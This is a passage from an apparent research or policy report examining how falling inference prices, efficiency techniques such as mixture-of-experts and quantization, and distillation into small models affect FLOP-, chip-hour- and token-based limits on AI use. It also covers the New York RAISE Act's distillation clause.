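Zhu could not establish whether the price per completed task was rising or falling. He multiplied each model's token price by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests, then adjusted for capability as before. One version of the index rose by 0.31 a year in logs, another rose by 0.79 and a third fell by 0.48, and the interval around each estimate included zero. Artificial Analysis had measured the token counts only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply the same counts to every earlier month, and those months supply two thirds of his observations. In the November 2026 revision of his paper, he withdrew the per-task result that the first version contained. He also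 replaced his earlier per-token rate of 0.73, because the August 2026 prices behind it came from a different source than his other prices.

### Why Zhu's rate is so much lower

A fall of 40% a year is a decrease by a factor of 1.7. Gundlach and colleagues found yearly factors of about 5 to 12, so the results differ even when expressed in the same units. Several differences between the studies help to explain the gap.

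Gundlach and colleagues focused on the best-value models, whereas Zhu gave every listing equal weight, including old models that few buyers would choose on cost. This difference in weighting explains only part of the gap between their estimates. Zhu also tracked the lowest token price among models above a set level of capability, which fell by a factor of 1.6 a year for models above the January 2025 median and 2.3 for models above the 75th percentile, both well below 5.

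The periods also differ. The MIT data end in November 2025, so they exclude the months of 2026 when Zhu's index was flat. But even in its fastest period, from February to December 2025, the index fell by a factor of only 2.4 a year. Zhu's cautious treatment of error also affects his estimate, though his least cautious method also gives a factor of 2.4.

Zhu's main index also differs in that it covers the price of a token, not the number of tokens used. Gundlach and colleagues argue that counting tokens made the decline they measured look slower, because newer reasoning models use more of them. But the number of tokens needed to reach a fixed score can also drop sharply. If the 725-fold fall in cost between o3 and Luna had come from token prices alone, o3 would have cost at least $870 per million output tokens, which is 725 times Luna's lowest price of $1.20. The highest token price in Epoch's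 earlier data is $60. Most of the saving must therefore have come from using fewer tokens, which a per-token index does not measure.

Accounting for these differences narrows the gap but doesn't close it. On GPQA Diamond the intervals overlap, with Zhu's fastest rate at 1.8 to 3.3 times a year and the MIT rate for all models at 2.1 to 6.8. On the mathematics test they do not. Zhu notes that the frontier studies used other periods and thresholds, and his per-task data cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier, too few to test Epoch's estimate of 13 times a year.

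A company close to a spending limit has a strong reason to look for the cheapest model that can do the job, so the studies of the cheapest models are probably the better guide for it. Zhu's index is more informative about buyers who choose models for other reasons and rarely switch.

### From prices to computation

All of these studies measured money. To see how a price relates to computation, let *f* be the number of FLOP per token, as before. Let *k* be what it costs the provider to perform one FLOP, and *m* the ratio of the price to that cost. The price of a token is then

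*p* = *f* × *k* × *m*.

Suppose the price falls tenfold because *f* falls by a factor of 4, *k* by 1.25 and *m* by 2. If a task still needs the same number of tokens, a fixed dollar limit now permits ten times as much work, while a fixed FLOP limit permits four times as much.

The provider's cost per FLOP depends partly on the price of chips and partly on how well the provider uses them. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth in computing speed per dollar at 49% a year since 2023. Providers serve many customers' requests in one batch so that a chip does not have to load the model's parameters from memory separately for each customer. Larger batches lower the cost per token but leave the number of operations per token almost unchanged.

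The ratio *m* depends on competition. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone can run the models and providers have little room to charge far above cost. On the mathematics test, Gundlach and colleagues found that costs fell by a factor of 4.7 a year for open-weight models and 11.7 for all models together. On GPQA, the factors were 4.6 and 5.3. They attribute part of the difference between open-weight models and all models to competition. After removing the estimated effect of cheaper chips from the open-weight rates, they estimate that better algorithms cut costs by a factor of about 3 a year.

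OpenAI's price cuts in July 2026 show how far price and computation can diverge. On 30 July, three weeks after launching GPT-5.6, the company cut Luna's price by 80% and Terra's by 20%. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the cuts to greater efficiency. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the company's more specific claim that better kernels (the low-level code that carries out a model's mathematics) had reduced the cost of serving users by 20%. A saving of that size would have lowered Luna's input price from $1.00 per million tokens to $0.80, but OpenAI set it at $0.20. Other engineering gains, a thinner margin or both must account for the rest. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) points to growing pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models.

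If Luna used as many tokens per task as before, its cost per task on Artificial Analysis's tests fell overnight from 21 cents to about 4 cents. Its computation per task may have fallen much less. Some of the kernel work avoided operations, which saves FLOP, and some ran operations in parallel, which saves only chip time. Either change would allow more tasks within a limit set in chip-hours.

Some customers pay less than the posted price. Zhu lists discounts for reusing earlier input, accepting delayed answers in batches, committing to a certain volume and signing large contracts. He could not observe how these discounts changed over time, so actual prices may have fallen faster or more slowly than his index. Some discounts reflect savings in computation. For GPT-5.6, input that the system has already processed and stored costs a tenth of the normal input price, according to *Announcing a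 major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. Volume discounts lower the customer's price without reducing the number of operations.

Which figure to use therefore depends on the limit. Customers under a spending cap should be assessed by the price they actually pay per task. An AI company that runs its own models pays no posted price, so a dollar limit on its internal use would allow more use as its production costs fell. None of the rates in the table below can be applied directly to a limit in FLOP.

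| Study | Measure | Period | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Lowest token price at a fixed score | April 2023 to March 2025 | Falls 9 to 900 times; 40 times for GPT-4's level on GPQA Diamond |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a whole benchmark at a fixed score | April 2024 to November 2025 | Falls 5 to 10 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a whole benchmark for the record-holding model | April 2024 to November 2025 | Rises 3 to 18 times |
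| Emberson and Roodman | Lowest cost per question at a fixed score | 2023 to 2026 | Falls 13 times |
| Zhu | Posted token price of the same models | January 2025 to July 2026 | Falls 1.07 times (7%) |
| Zhu | Token price at constant capability, whole market | January 2025 to July 2026 | Falls 1.7 times (40%); 1.4 to 2.4 times across methods |
| Zhu | Price per completed task at constant capability | April 2025 to July 2026 | Direction not established |

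## Algorithmic efficiency: fewer operations for the same result

A limit set in FLOP allows more work when a model needs fewer operations per token or fewer tokens per task. These gains are called algorithmic efficiency, and nobody knows their pace precisely. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the error bars on published estimates range from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. Most of these estimates also concern training compute, while an inference limit depends on the compute needed to run a model.

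### Training a model and running it

A developer can reduce training computation without reducing inference computation. If a company finds a way to produce the same model with a third of the training computation, the finished model still has as many parameters and needs as many operations per token, so a limit on inference computation permits as much work as before. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a more efficient model as one that reaches the same performance with less training or inference computation, and gives a single rate of improvement for both, 2 to 6 times a year.

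The framework in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) helps to show which efficiency gains in training also reduce the computation needed to run a model. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. Running the model takes about 2 × *N* operations per token, regardless of *D*. If a better design lets a model with half as many parameters perform equally well, training and running it both take half the computation. If better text lets the model learn as much from half as many tokens, only training takes less computation. Epoch AI reports that an attempt to separate the two effects attributed most of the gain to better use of data, but the uncertainty was very large and small changes to the method sometimes reversed the result.

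Developers can also use more efficient training to make models that are cheaper to run. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of text takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The same computation would train a model half the size on twice as much text. The smaller model would normally be a little weaker, but a better training method can make up the difference, and the model then needs half as many operations per token. Gundlach and colleagues use the rule of thumb that the number of parameters grows with the square root of training computation. By that rule, a ninefold reduction in training computation corresponds to a threefold reduction in computation per token. Cheaper training also helps companies build stronger large models, which they can then use to train small ones.

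A model that takes less computation to train can cost more to run. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, compares two Alibaba models released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, took about a tenth of the training computation of Qwen2.5-72B and did better on tests. It still cost more to run, because providers charged a similar price per token and it generated many more tokens per answer. However, it may have needed fewer operations per answer, because it uses about 3 billion parameters per token (the "A3B" in its name), while the older model uses 72 billion. It would have to generate more than 24 times as many tokens to need more operations.

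### Techniques that avoid operations

A dense model uses all its parameters to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits most of its parameters into separate blocks called experts. For each token, a small component called the router scores every expert and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The model skips the other experts for that token, combines the outputs of the chosen ones, and repeats the process in its next layer.

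Suppose a mixture-of-experts model has 1 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active for any one token. At about two operations per active parameter, it needs 10^11 FLOP per token. A dense model of the same size needs 2 × 10^12, or 20 times as many, because all its parameters are active. If a task takes 50,000 tokens, the limit of 10^24 FLOP a year from the earlier examples allows 200 million tasks a year on the mixture-of-experts model and 10 million on the dense one.

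At a fixed level of capability, however, the design is less than 20 times more efficient, because a dense model with a trillion parameters would probably be more capable if trained equally well. The fair comparison is with a smaller dense model that performs the same. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a blog post whose author disclaims expertise in the subject, puts the gain in training efficiency at two to three times. In the price data of Gundlach and colleagues, many of the best-value open models at moderate and high spending were mixture-of-experts models, but dense models were better value at the lowest accuracy. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an expert below a certain size is not useful, which would leave small models with little to gain from the design. They also warn that the mixture-of-experts models were often newer and may have had other advantages.

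Mixture-of-experts models save operations but not memory, because the router may choose any expert and the machine has to hold all of them. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026).

Counting two operations per parameter also underestimates the work for long texts, because it leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares the current token with earlier ones to work out which matter. This work grows with the length of the text. Suppose the model above has 60 layers and represents each token as a list of 8,000 numbers. Comparing one token with 100,000 earlier ones and combining the results takes about 4 × 60 × 8,000 × 100,000 = 1.9 × 10^11 FLOP, nearly twice the 10^11 or so for the parameters. Sparse attention compares the token with only a selection of earlier ones. With a selection of 5,000, attention takes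 about 10^10 FLOP, and the total per token falls from about 2.9 × 10^11 to about 1.1 × 10^11, not counting the work of choosing the selection. The technique saves almost nothing on a question of a few hundred tokens.

Models can also reuse stored intermediate results. For each token it processes, a model computes lists of numbers, called keys and values, that it reuses for every later token. Without stored keys and values, it would have to reprocess all the preceding text for each new token. Storing them in a key-value cache is standard practice within a single reply, so any realistic baseline already includes this saving.

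Reusing computation across requests can save more. Suppose 100 employees each ask a question about the same 40,000-token manual, and each question and its answer together take 2,000 tokens. A system that reprocesses the manual for every question processes 4.2 million tokens. One that stores the results of the first reading processes 240,000, although it must still compute attention from the new tokens to the stored ones. The saving depends on how often requests share the same text, so an office where everyone works on different documents would gain little.

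Finally, developers can train a model to reach its answer in fewer tokens. This lowers *t*, the number of tokens per task, whereas the other techniques lower *f*, the operations per token. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning substantially less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. It also compares two OpenAI models on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million.

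Token use fell 8.6-fold, but cost fell only about threefold because each GPT-5.2 token was more expensive. If the higher price reflects a larger model, operations also fell less than 8.6-fold. Outsiders cannot calculate the reduction in operations without knowing how many parameters each model uses.

### Techniques that keep the chip busy

Chips can do arithmetic faster than they can fetch numbers from memory. A chip generating a reply one token at a time has to fetch the active parameters again for each token, so it spends much of its time waiting for them.

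Speculative decoding reduces the waiting. A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks the whole draft in a single pass. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and replaces that one with its own choice. If it accepts three tokens of a four-token draft, the pass yields four tokens, including the correction, which would otherwise have taken four passes. But the pass processes five tokens: the last confirmed one and the four in the draft. At 10^11 FLOP each, that is 1.25 × 10^11 FLOP per token produced, plus a little for the small model. In this example, speculative decoding saves chip time but uses about a quarter more operations.

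FlashAttention, which reorders the attention calculation so that the chip moves less data, also saves time without reducing the number of operations much. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* classes it among "optimizations" that would not show up in a count of FLOP. The paper argues that such gains cannot compound forever, because no chip can exceed 100% of its peak speed. The example chip from earlier achieves a quarter of its peak, so fuller use could at most quadruple its output. Such optimizations would loosen a limit set in chip-hours until the chips reached their peak speed, and could then loosen it further only with faster chips.

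### Counting operations at lower precision

Developers commonly store a model's parameters as 16-bit numbers, but they can round them to 8 or 4 bits, which is called quantization. This usually loses some accuracy, but the model takes up less memory and a suitable chip can do more multiplications per second. The number of multiplications per token stays the same.

The effect on a FLOP limit therefore depends on how the rule defines an operation. If every operation counts as one, switching from 16 bits to 8 doesn't change the number of tasks the limit permits, although a suitable chip may finish them in about half the time. If the rule weights operations by bit length, an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one, so the same limit permits twice as many tasks at 8 bits and four times as many at 4 bits.

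A simple count of operations therefore measures delegated work more consistently, but a count weighted by bit width tracks chip time more closely, and an inspector can check chip time. Under the weighted count, a company that starts at 16 bits can reduce its recorded use by a factor of at most 16 through rounding, because no number can have fewer than one bit.

The definition also has to cover integer operations. Strictly speaking, a FLOP is an operation on floating-point numbers, the usual form in which computers handle decimals. But some quantized models do most of their arithmetic on integers, and a meter that counted only floating-point operations would miss most of it.

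Whether a data centre exceeds a rate limit can depend on the precision at which its speed is measured. Suppose a data centre has 60,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second at 16 bits and twice that at 8 bits. Its combined speed is 6 × 10^19 operations per second at 16 bits and 1.2 × 10^20 at 8 bits. A cap of 10^20 would allow the data centre if speed were measured at 16 bits but prohibit it if speed were measured at 8 bits, so the rule has to name the precision.

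The table shows how each technique changes the work that a fixed limit permits under three different meters.

| Technique | Limit in FLOP | Limit in chip-hours | Limit in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts | More work | More work | No change |
| Sparse attention | More work on long texts | More work on long texts | No change |
| Reuse of stored results | More work | More work | No change, unless the rule exempts stored input |
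| Fewer tokens per answer | More work | More work | More work |
| Speculative decoding | Slightly less work | More work | No change |
| Lower-precision arithmetic | No change, or more work if the rule weights by bit length | More work | No change |

### Estimates for training

The usual starting point is a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, which measured how well 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted the next token in standard collections of text. The computation needed to train a model to a given quality of prediction halved about every eight months, falling by a factor of about 3 a year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a factor of roughly 5.3 to 1.8 a year. The study covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and not later steps such as training it to reason.

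Part of that trend may come from a single older invention, the transformer, which is the design behind current language models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), another paper led by Gundlach, compares it with the even older LSTM. According to Epoch AI, the transformer's advantage was 6.3 times at 10^15 FLOP of training and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. Developers switched designs once, but the measured gain kept growing as they trained larger models. The measured rate of progress therefore depends on model size and the baseline. For training runs of 10^23 FLOP, the paper's figures imply a gain of 2.23 times a year, but this extrapolates from experiments that used less than 10^18 FLOP.

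Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, cover newer models and a wider range of tests. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability number for each model, *C*, and related it to training computation *F*:

*C* = *k* × log(*F*) + *b*.

Here *k* measures how much capability rises with more computation, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of *k* averages 0.168 across three families of Meta's Llama models, each with the same training method throughout. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

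The range is 1 to 50, mostly because the three families give different values of *k*. The central estimates are 5 and 4 times a year for the first two Llama families and 20 for Llama 3.1. Tracking the models with the best algorithms for their time, instead of the most capable ones, gives a central estimate of 9. These calculations exclude models identified as distilled.

Scher, who also led MIRI's draft treaty, includes distilled models because he wants to measure "catch-up" progress, which is how quickly developers learn to reach an existing level of capability with less training computation. He took a series of score levels on Artificial Analysis's index and, for each one, fitted a trend through the models that reached it with the least training computation. For 2023 to 2025, the median across levels was a 16-fold reduction a year, and an average using his own weights was nearly 60-fold.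 Taking other evidence into account, he estimates a reduction of about 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

The rates for individual capability levels ranged from about 2 to nearly 30,000 times a year, which a commenter took as a sign that the method was unreliable. The commenter also suspected that two models with unusually heavy training, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. Scher removed both and still got 16 and 44 times a year. The commenter's own forecast for one capability level was a reduction of about 13 times in a year, not far from Scher's 20.

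A larger problem for an inference limit is that Scher tested reasoning models at their highest effort. If a model reaches a score with less training because it reasons for longer, his method counts this as an efficiency gain, even though the model may use more of the inference limit on each task.

Epoch AI's article reviews these and other studies and gives a best guess that efficiency improves 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Its author suspects that better data accounts for much of the progress. Barnett cites a range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year and concludes that governments would have to lower training thresholds as efficiency improved.

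Applying any of these training rates directly to an inference limit would probably overstate how fast the limit loosens. By the square-root rule, training gains of 3, 6, 16 and 60 times a year correspond to yearly reductions in compute per token by factors of about 1.7, 2.4, 4 and 7.7. This conversion is rough because it assumes that developers shrink the model and its training text in proportion, and it ignores changes in how many tokens the model writes.

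### Direct estimates for running models

Few researchers have estimated inference efficiency directly. Gundlach and colleagues used the prices of open-weight models to estimate that it improves by a factor of about 3 a year, based on two benchmarks. The factor was 3.2 on GPQA Diamond and 3.3 on the mathematics test. They corrected for hardware by assuming that the same computing performance gets 30% cheaper each year. Epoch's more recent figure for hardware, a gain of 49% a year, would lower both factors to about 3.1.

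These results come from the models that offered the best value when they appeared. When all open models are included, the factor falls to 1.9 on the mathematics test and 0.85 on GPQA Diamond. The GPQA figure would mean that efficiency got slightly worse, but its interval runs from 0.4 to 1.7. Gundlach and colleagues compare their main estimate with a study of energy use that controlled for hardware and found a 3.1-fold gain from 2023 to 2025. If that gain covers the two years together, it is only about 1.8-fold a year.

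In an earlier LessWrong post, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues compared what old and new open models cost in mid-2025. Providers were running all of them on current chips, so the comparison needed no correction for hardware. A regression across models gave a gain of about 3 to 4 times a year, while the cheapest models at each level of quality gave about 12 times. They summarized the range as 3 to 10 times a year.

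Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools the newer GPQA estimate with three estimates for training, because the inference estimate rests on few models and a short period. His central rate is about 2.5 times a year, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5. He studies whether an intelligence explosion could happen without more chips or people, which depends on efficiency because efficiency determines how much research labour a fixed stock of chips can supply. In his simulations, learning this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for learning all five other inputs together.

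A gain of about 3 times a year is thus a reasonable central estimate for open models, but it doesn't measure savings in FLOP alone. Even after the correction for hardware, it includes the effects of lower-precision arithmetic, better scheduling and any fall in providers' margins, none of which has to reduce the number of operations. The gain in FLOP is therefore probably smaller, though we can't tell from prices by how much.

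The LessWrong post also tracks the smallest number of active parameters with which any open model reached a given test score, a measure closer to what a regulator would need. The trend differed widely between strong and weak models, so a single rate would not describe both. A regulator would also have to multiply active parameters by the number of tokens each model used, since a small model that reasons at length can need as many operations as a large one that answers immediately.

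## Distillation into small models

A developer can reduce the number of parameters a task needs through distillation, which means training a small model (the student) to imitate a large one (the teacher). After training, the student runs without the teacher, so each answer requires only the student's operations. A company under a FLOP limit can therefore delegate more of any work that the student does well enough.

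### How a student learns from a teacher

In the simplest method, the developer sends the teacher a large set of questions, keeps the good answers, and trains the student to predict them token by token. If the teacher is a reasoning model, the developer can also keep its reasoning traces, so that the student learns the intermediate steps.

A developer with full access to the teacher can use its probabilities as well. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The text itself records only the token that came next, while the probabilities also show which alternatives would have been nearly as good. If the teacher gives token *x* the probability *p*(*x*) and the student gives it *q*(*x*), training reduces

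Σ *p*(*x*) × log(*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)),

where the sum runs over all tokens. It reaches zero when the two models agree.

Distillation can save much more compute than it uses. If the teacher is the mixture-of-experts model from the previous section, which needs 10^11 FLOP per token, writing 600,000 reasoning examples of 10,000 tokens each takes 6 × 10^20 FLOP. Training a student with 4 billion parameters on those 6 billion tokens takes another 1.4 × 10^20. The student then needs 8 × 10^9 FLOP per token, 12.5 times fewer than the teacher. At 50,000 tokens per task, it saves as much compute as distillation used after about 160,000 tasks. A company limited to 10^24 FLOP a year would use less than a thousandth of that on distillation, and could then complete 2.5 billion tasks a year instead of 200 million. This assumes that the student does the tasks equally well and in the same number of tokens.

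Distillation differs from compression, which alters an existing model's own parameters, for example by rounding them or deleting the least important ones. It also differs from ordinary fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new examples and leaves its size unchanged. In practice the terms overlap, because the student is often a small, already trained model that the developer fine-tunes on the teacher's output. This fine-tuning counts as distillation because the examples come from another model.

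Fine-tuning can also loosen a limit if it makes a small model good enough for a job that used to need a large one. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) tests this on relation extraction, which means identifying how the people and things named in a text are connected. After tuning, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters averaged 0.83 out of 1 across nine datasets on F1, a score that penalizes both missed and false connections. Tuned small models rivalled frontier models that had received no examples of the task. But relation extraction is a narrow task, so the result is weak evidence about general office work.

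### How much performance survives

In the older results that Pistillo and Villalobos collected, student models were up to about ten times smaller than their teacher models. TinyBERT, for example, was 7.5 times smaller than BERT, an early Google language model.

Distillation has since improved. *Collaborative Reasoning Distillation via Cross-Feedback and Coherent Curation* (2026) combines several teachers and selects their reasoning step by step. The resulting 4-billion-parameter student scored 97.3% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 70.3% on the 2025 AIME. The method matched earlier models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 that had 4.7 to 8 times as many parameters, and it used a twelfth of the training data. Because both sets of models are distilled, the difference reflects progress in distillation. If the answers are equally long, solving the same problems now takes between a fifth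 and an eighth as many operations.

Accuracy on other kinds of reasoning falls more as the student shrinks. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) compares students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, all distilled from the same 32-billion-parameter teacher. The table shows their accuracy on puzzles about the order of several objects and on a task that requires closing nested brackets.

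| Task | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering three objects | 48% | 73% | 88% | 96% |
| Ordering five objects | 29% | 47% | 56% | 69% |
| Ordering seven objects | 10% | 41% | 38% | 62% |
| Closing nested brackets | 1% | 7% | 24% | 38% |

The largest student almost always solves the three-object puzzle but fails more than a third of the time with seven. The smallest scores below the 14% expected from guessing on the seven-object puzzle.

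A student that fails often may not save any computation. On the bracket task, the student with 1.5 billion parameters needs 4.7 times fewer operations per attempt than the one with 7 billion, but it succeeds 7% of the time instead of 38%. If a program checks each answer and the student tries again after a failure, the smaller student uses about 16% more operations per correct answer. This estimate assumes that answers are equally long and that each attempt has the same chance of success. But a model often fails the same problem repeatedly, which would put the smaller student at a greater disadvantage.

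The student's performance also depends on how the teacher explains its reasoning. When the researchers replaced the teacher with QwQ, a model of the same size that reasons at greater length, the 7-billion-parameter student improved to 67% on the seven-object puzzles but fell to 25% on the bracket task. *TeacherGRPO* (2026) trains the teacher to reason in a way the student can follow. Compared with ordinary distillation, this raised students' average scores across four reasoning benchmarks by 7.4 points for Alibaba's Qwen models and 3.6 points for Google's Gemma models.

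### Cheap and flagship models

Most buyers choose between the expensive and cheap models that a provider sells, and never distil their own. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) compared OpenAI's cheapest GPT-5.6 model, Luna, with GPT-5.5, which had been the company's flagship eleven weeks earlier. At launch Luna cost a fifth as much per token. OpenAI had published scores for both models on 23 benchmarks, and Luna scored higher on 9 and lower on 14.

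Luna's wins were mostly in work that companies might delegate. It led on 7 of the 10 benchmarks that Kaliaperumal classed as agentic or professional, which include software engineering, health questions and office automation. It did worse on GPQA, the very hard mathematics of FrontierMath and tasks involving images. The widest gap was in long-context recall, which means finding details in a very long input. Luna scored 41.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.5%. A company could therefore move many short jobs to Luna but might still need a larger model to search a long case file.

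These are mostly OpenAI's own figures, and a vendor's test conditions can raise its models' scores. On SWE-bench Verified, for instance, GPT-5.5 scored 85.1% in OpenAI's report but 82.6% when Kaliaperumal reconstructed its score from independent tests. Kaliaperumal also compared Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, using Artificial Analysis's costs per task, which reflect token use as well as price. With both models at maximum effort, Sol scored about eight points higher on an intelligence index and cost about five times as much. OpenAI later cut Luna's price by a further 80%.

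None of this shows that distillation made Luna cheap. Kaliaperumal does not identify Luna as a distilled model, and its price does not show how large it is or how OpenAI trained it. Better training data, a more efficient design or a smaller profit margin could produce the same price.

### Open models and local machines

Open-weight models give better evidence about computation because anyone can count their parameters. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier on several measures, including GPQA and LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Epoch concluded that any frontier capability would probably be widely available and unrestricted within a year.

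Open models can be very large, however. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, was competitive with the best closed models, according to Kaliaperumal. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits each, far too much for a consumer graphics card. The release of a strong open model therefore does not by itself mean that the same work now takes few FLOP.

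*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of small models. It tested more than 20 models that use at most 20 billion parameters per token and can run on a powerful personal computer. The questions included 500,000 real ChatGPT prompts, 500,000 general reasoning questions and about 38,500 exam questions. For the ChatGPT prompts, another AI model judged whether the small model's answer was at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model. For the rest, the study compared each response with a known answer.

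The best single model of 2025, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, succeeded on 71.3% of the questions, up from 23.2% for the best local model of 2023 and 48.7% for that of 2024. The success rate therefore tripled in two years, while all the models stayed under 20 billion active parameters. GPT-OSS-120B is local only in a loose sense, since it has 120 billion parameters in total and ran on an Apple computer with 128 gigabytes of memory. On an iPhone 16 Pro, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters answered 38% of a test sample correctly and took 37 seconds per question.

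The study's headline figure is higher, at 88.7%, but it depends on always sending each question to whichever of the 20 or more models will answer it best. Having so many models raises the chance that at least one is right. Saad-Falcon and colleagues acknowledge this effect, which even lets the local models as a group beat the best of three frontier models on the reasoning tests. Using Qwen3-235B as the standard for chat also makes the test easier than comparing against the strongest closed models would.

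A less idealized estimate comes from their simulation of 80.2 million queries in one day. Software sends each query either to one of four small models or to Qwen3-235B. If it chooses correctly 80% of the time and misdirected queries go back to the large model, total computation falls by 61.8%. A fixed FLOP limit covering all the machines would then permit about 2.6 times as many queries, or 4.4 times as many if every choice were correct.

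These queries were all single questions. Local models did much worse on longer jobs that required tool use over many steps. The strongest one completed 37.5% of 80 tasks in a computer terminal and 14.2% of 165 research and assistance tasks. It scored only about two points higher on eight H100s, so the weakness lies in the model rather than the personal computer. Model size does not fully explain the weakness either, because Qwen3-235B scored just 5.5% on the assistance tasks. Saad-Falcon and colleagues did not run a closed frontier model on these tasks, and they describe this part of the study as a sanity check.

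They also do not separate distilled models from others, so the 2023 to 2025 gains show how much more a small model can now do, but not how much of the improvement came from distillation.

### Charging the teacher's training to the student

A company could use distillation to get around a rule based on training computation by training a very large model, never releasing it, and selling a distilled student that falls below the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that a regulator could either cover every student whose teacher exceeds the threshold or lower the threshold about tenfold for any model that learned from another. Aguirre's accounting, described earlier, works like the first option, since it adds the teacher's training computation to the student's total.

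New York briefly had its own distillation clause. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's own final training run cost more than $5 million. The act defined distillation as supervised learning that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities".

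The $5 million minimum would have exempted most students. The chip from the first section performs 9 × 10^17 FLOP an hour and rents for $3 an hour, so $5 million buys about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The 4-billion-parameter student above would cost roughly $500 to train, or about $2,500 including the teacher's examples. Even a student trained with 10^24 FLOP would cost only $3.3 million and be exempt, even if its teacher had used 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The definition was also unclear about how similar the two models' capabilities had to be.

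Lawmakers later removed both the distillation clause and the dollar threshold, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul had signed the original act in December 2025 on the understanding that they would amend it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The current text, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and, like California's SB 53, counts later modifications of the model toward it. It does not mention the training of a separate teacher, so a student trained with 10^24 FLOP would probably fall outside the definition regardless of its teacher.

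Restoring the clause would help with a training threshold, because the teacher's training is evidence of what the student may be able to do. It would not change the reading on an inference meter. Aguirre's accounting doesn't change it either, because his speed cap counts only the computation added between one output and the next. For a cluster running at 10^18 FLOP/s, the meter gives the same reading whether the cluster produces 10 million tokens a second with the teacher from the earlier example or 125 million with the student.

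A distillation clause could still matter if an inference limit applied only to models above some training threshold, because a company could otherwise escape the limit by moving its work to a student model. The clause would make the student's operations count, but the student would still use 12.5 times fewer of them per token.

### Whether small models depend on large ones

A defender of fixed limits could reply that distillation requires a teacher model. If governments slow the training of stronger models, developers of small models will have no better teachers to copy, and their progress should slow too.

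*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) trained models with fewer than a billion parameters to summarize text, using two teachers of equal size. The teacher that reasoned before answering scored 88.6 on a quality checklist, and the other scored 68.8. Their students scored 75.1 and 56.9, so the students differed by nearly as much as the teachers. The weaker teacher's student did no better than the same model without distillation, which suggests that distilling from a mediocre teacher may not help on a given task.

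However, the best teacher is often not the strongest model. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) paired many teachers and students and found that teachers with 671 billion and 235 billion parameters often produced worse students than QwQ, which has 32 billion. Very strong teachers were a poor match for very weak students. Developers can therefore improve students by choosing or adapting an existing teacher, as TeacherGRPO does. A student can also surpass its teacher. In one experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, an agent learned partly from several specialized teachers and partly from its own practice, and finished 42% ahead of an agent trained from scratch. The experiment used reinforcement learning with much simpler systems, so it is weak evidence about language models.

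Small models can also get help from a stronger model without copying its answers. In *OpenJarvis* (2026), a system for running AI on personal devices, a frontier model studies records of a local model's work and edits the setup around it. The local model then runs without calling the cloud. Spread over six months at 100 queries a day, the frontier model's help costs less than a tenth of a cent per query, or at most about $18 in total. Even without this help, the local systems matched or beat cloud models on four of eight benchmarks.

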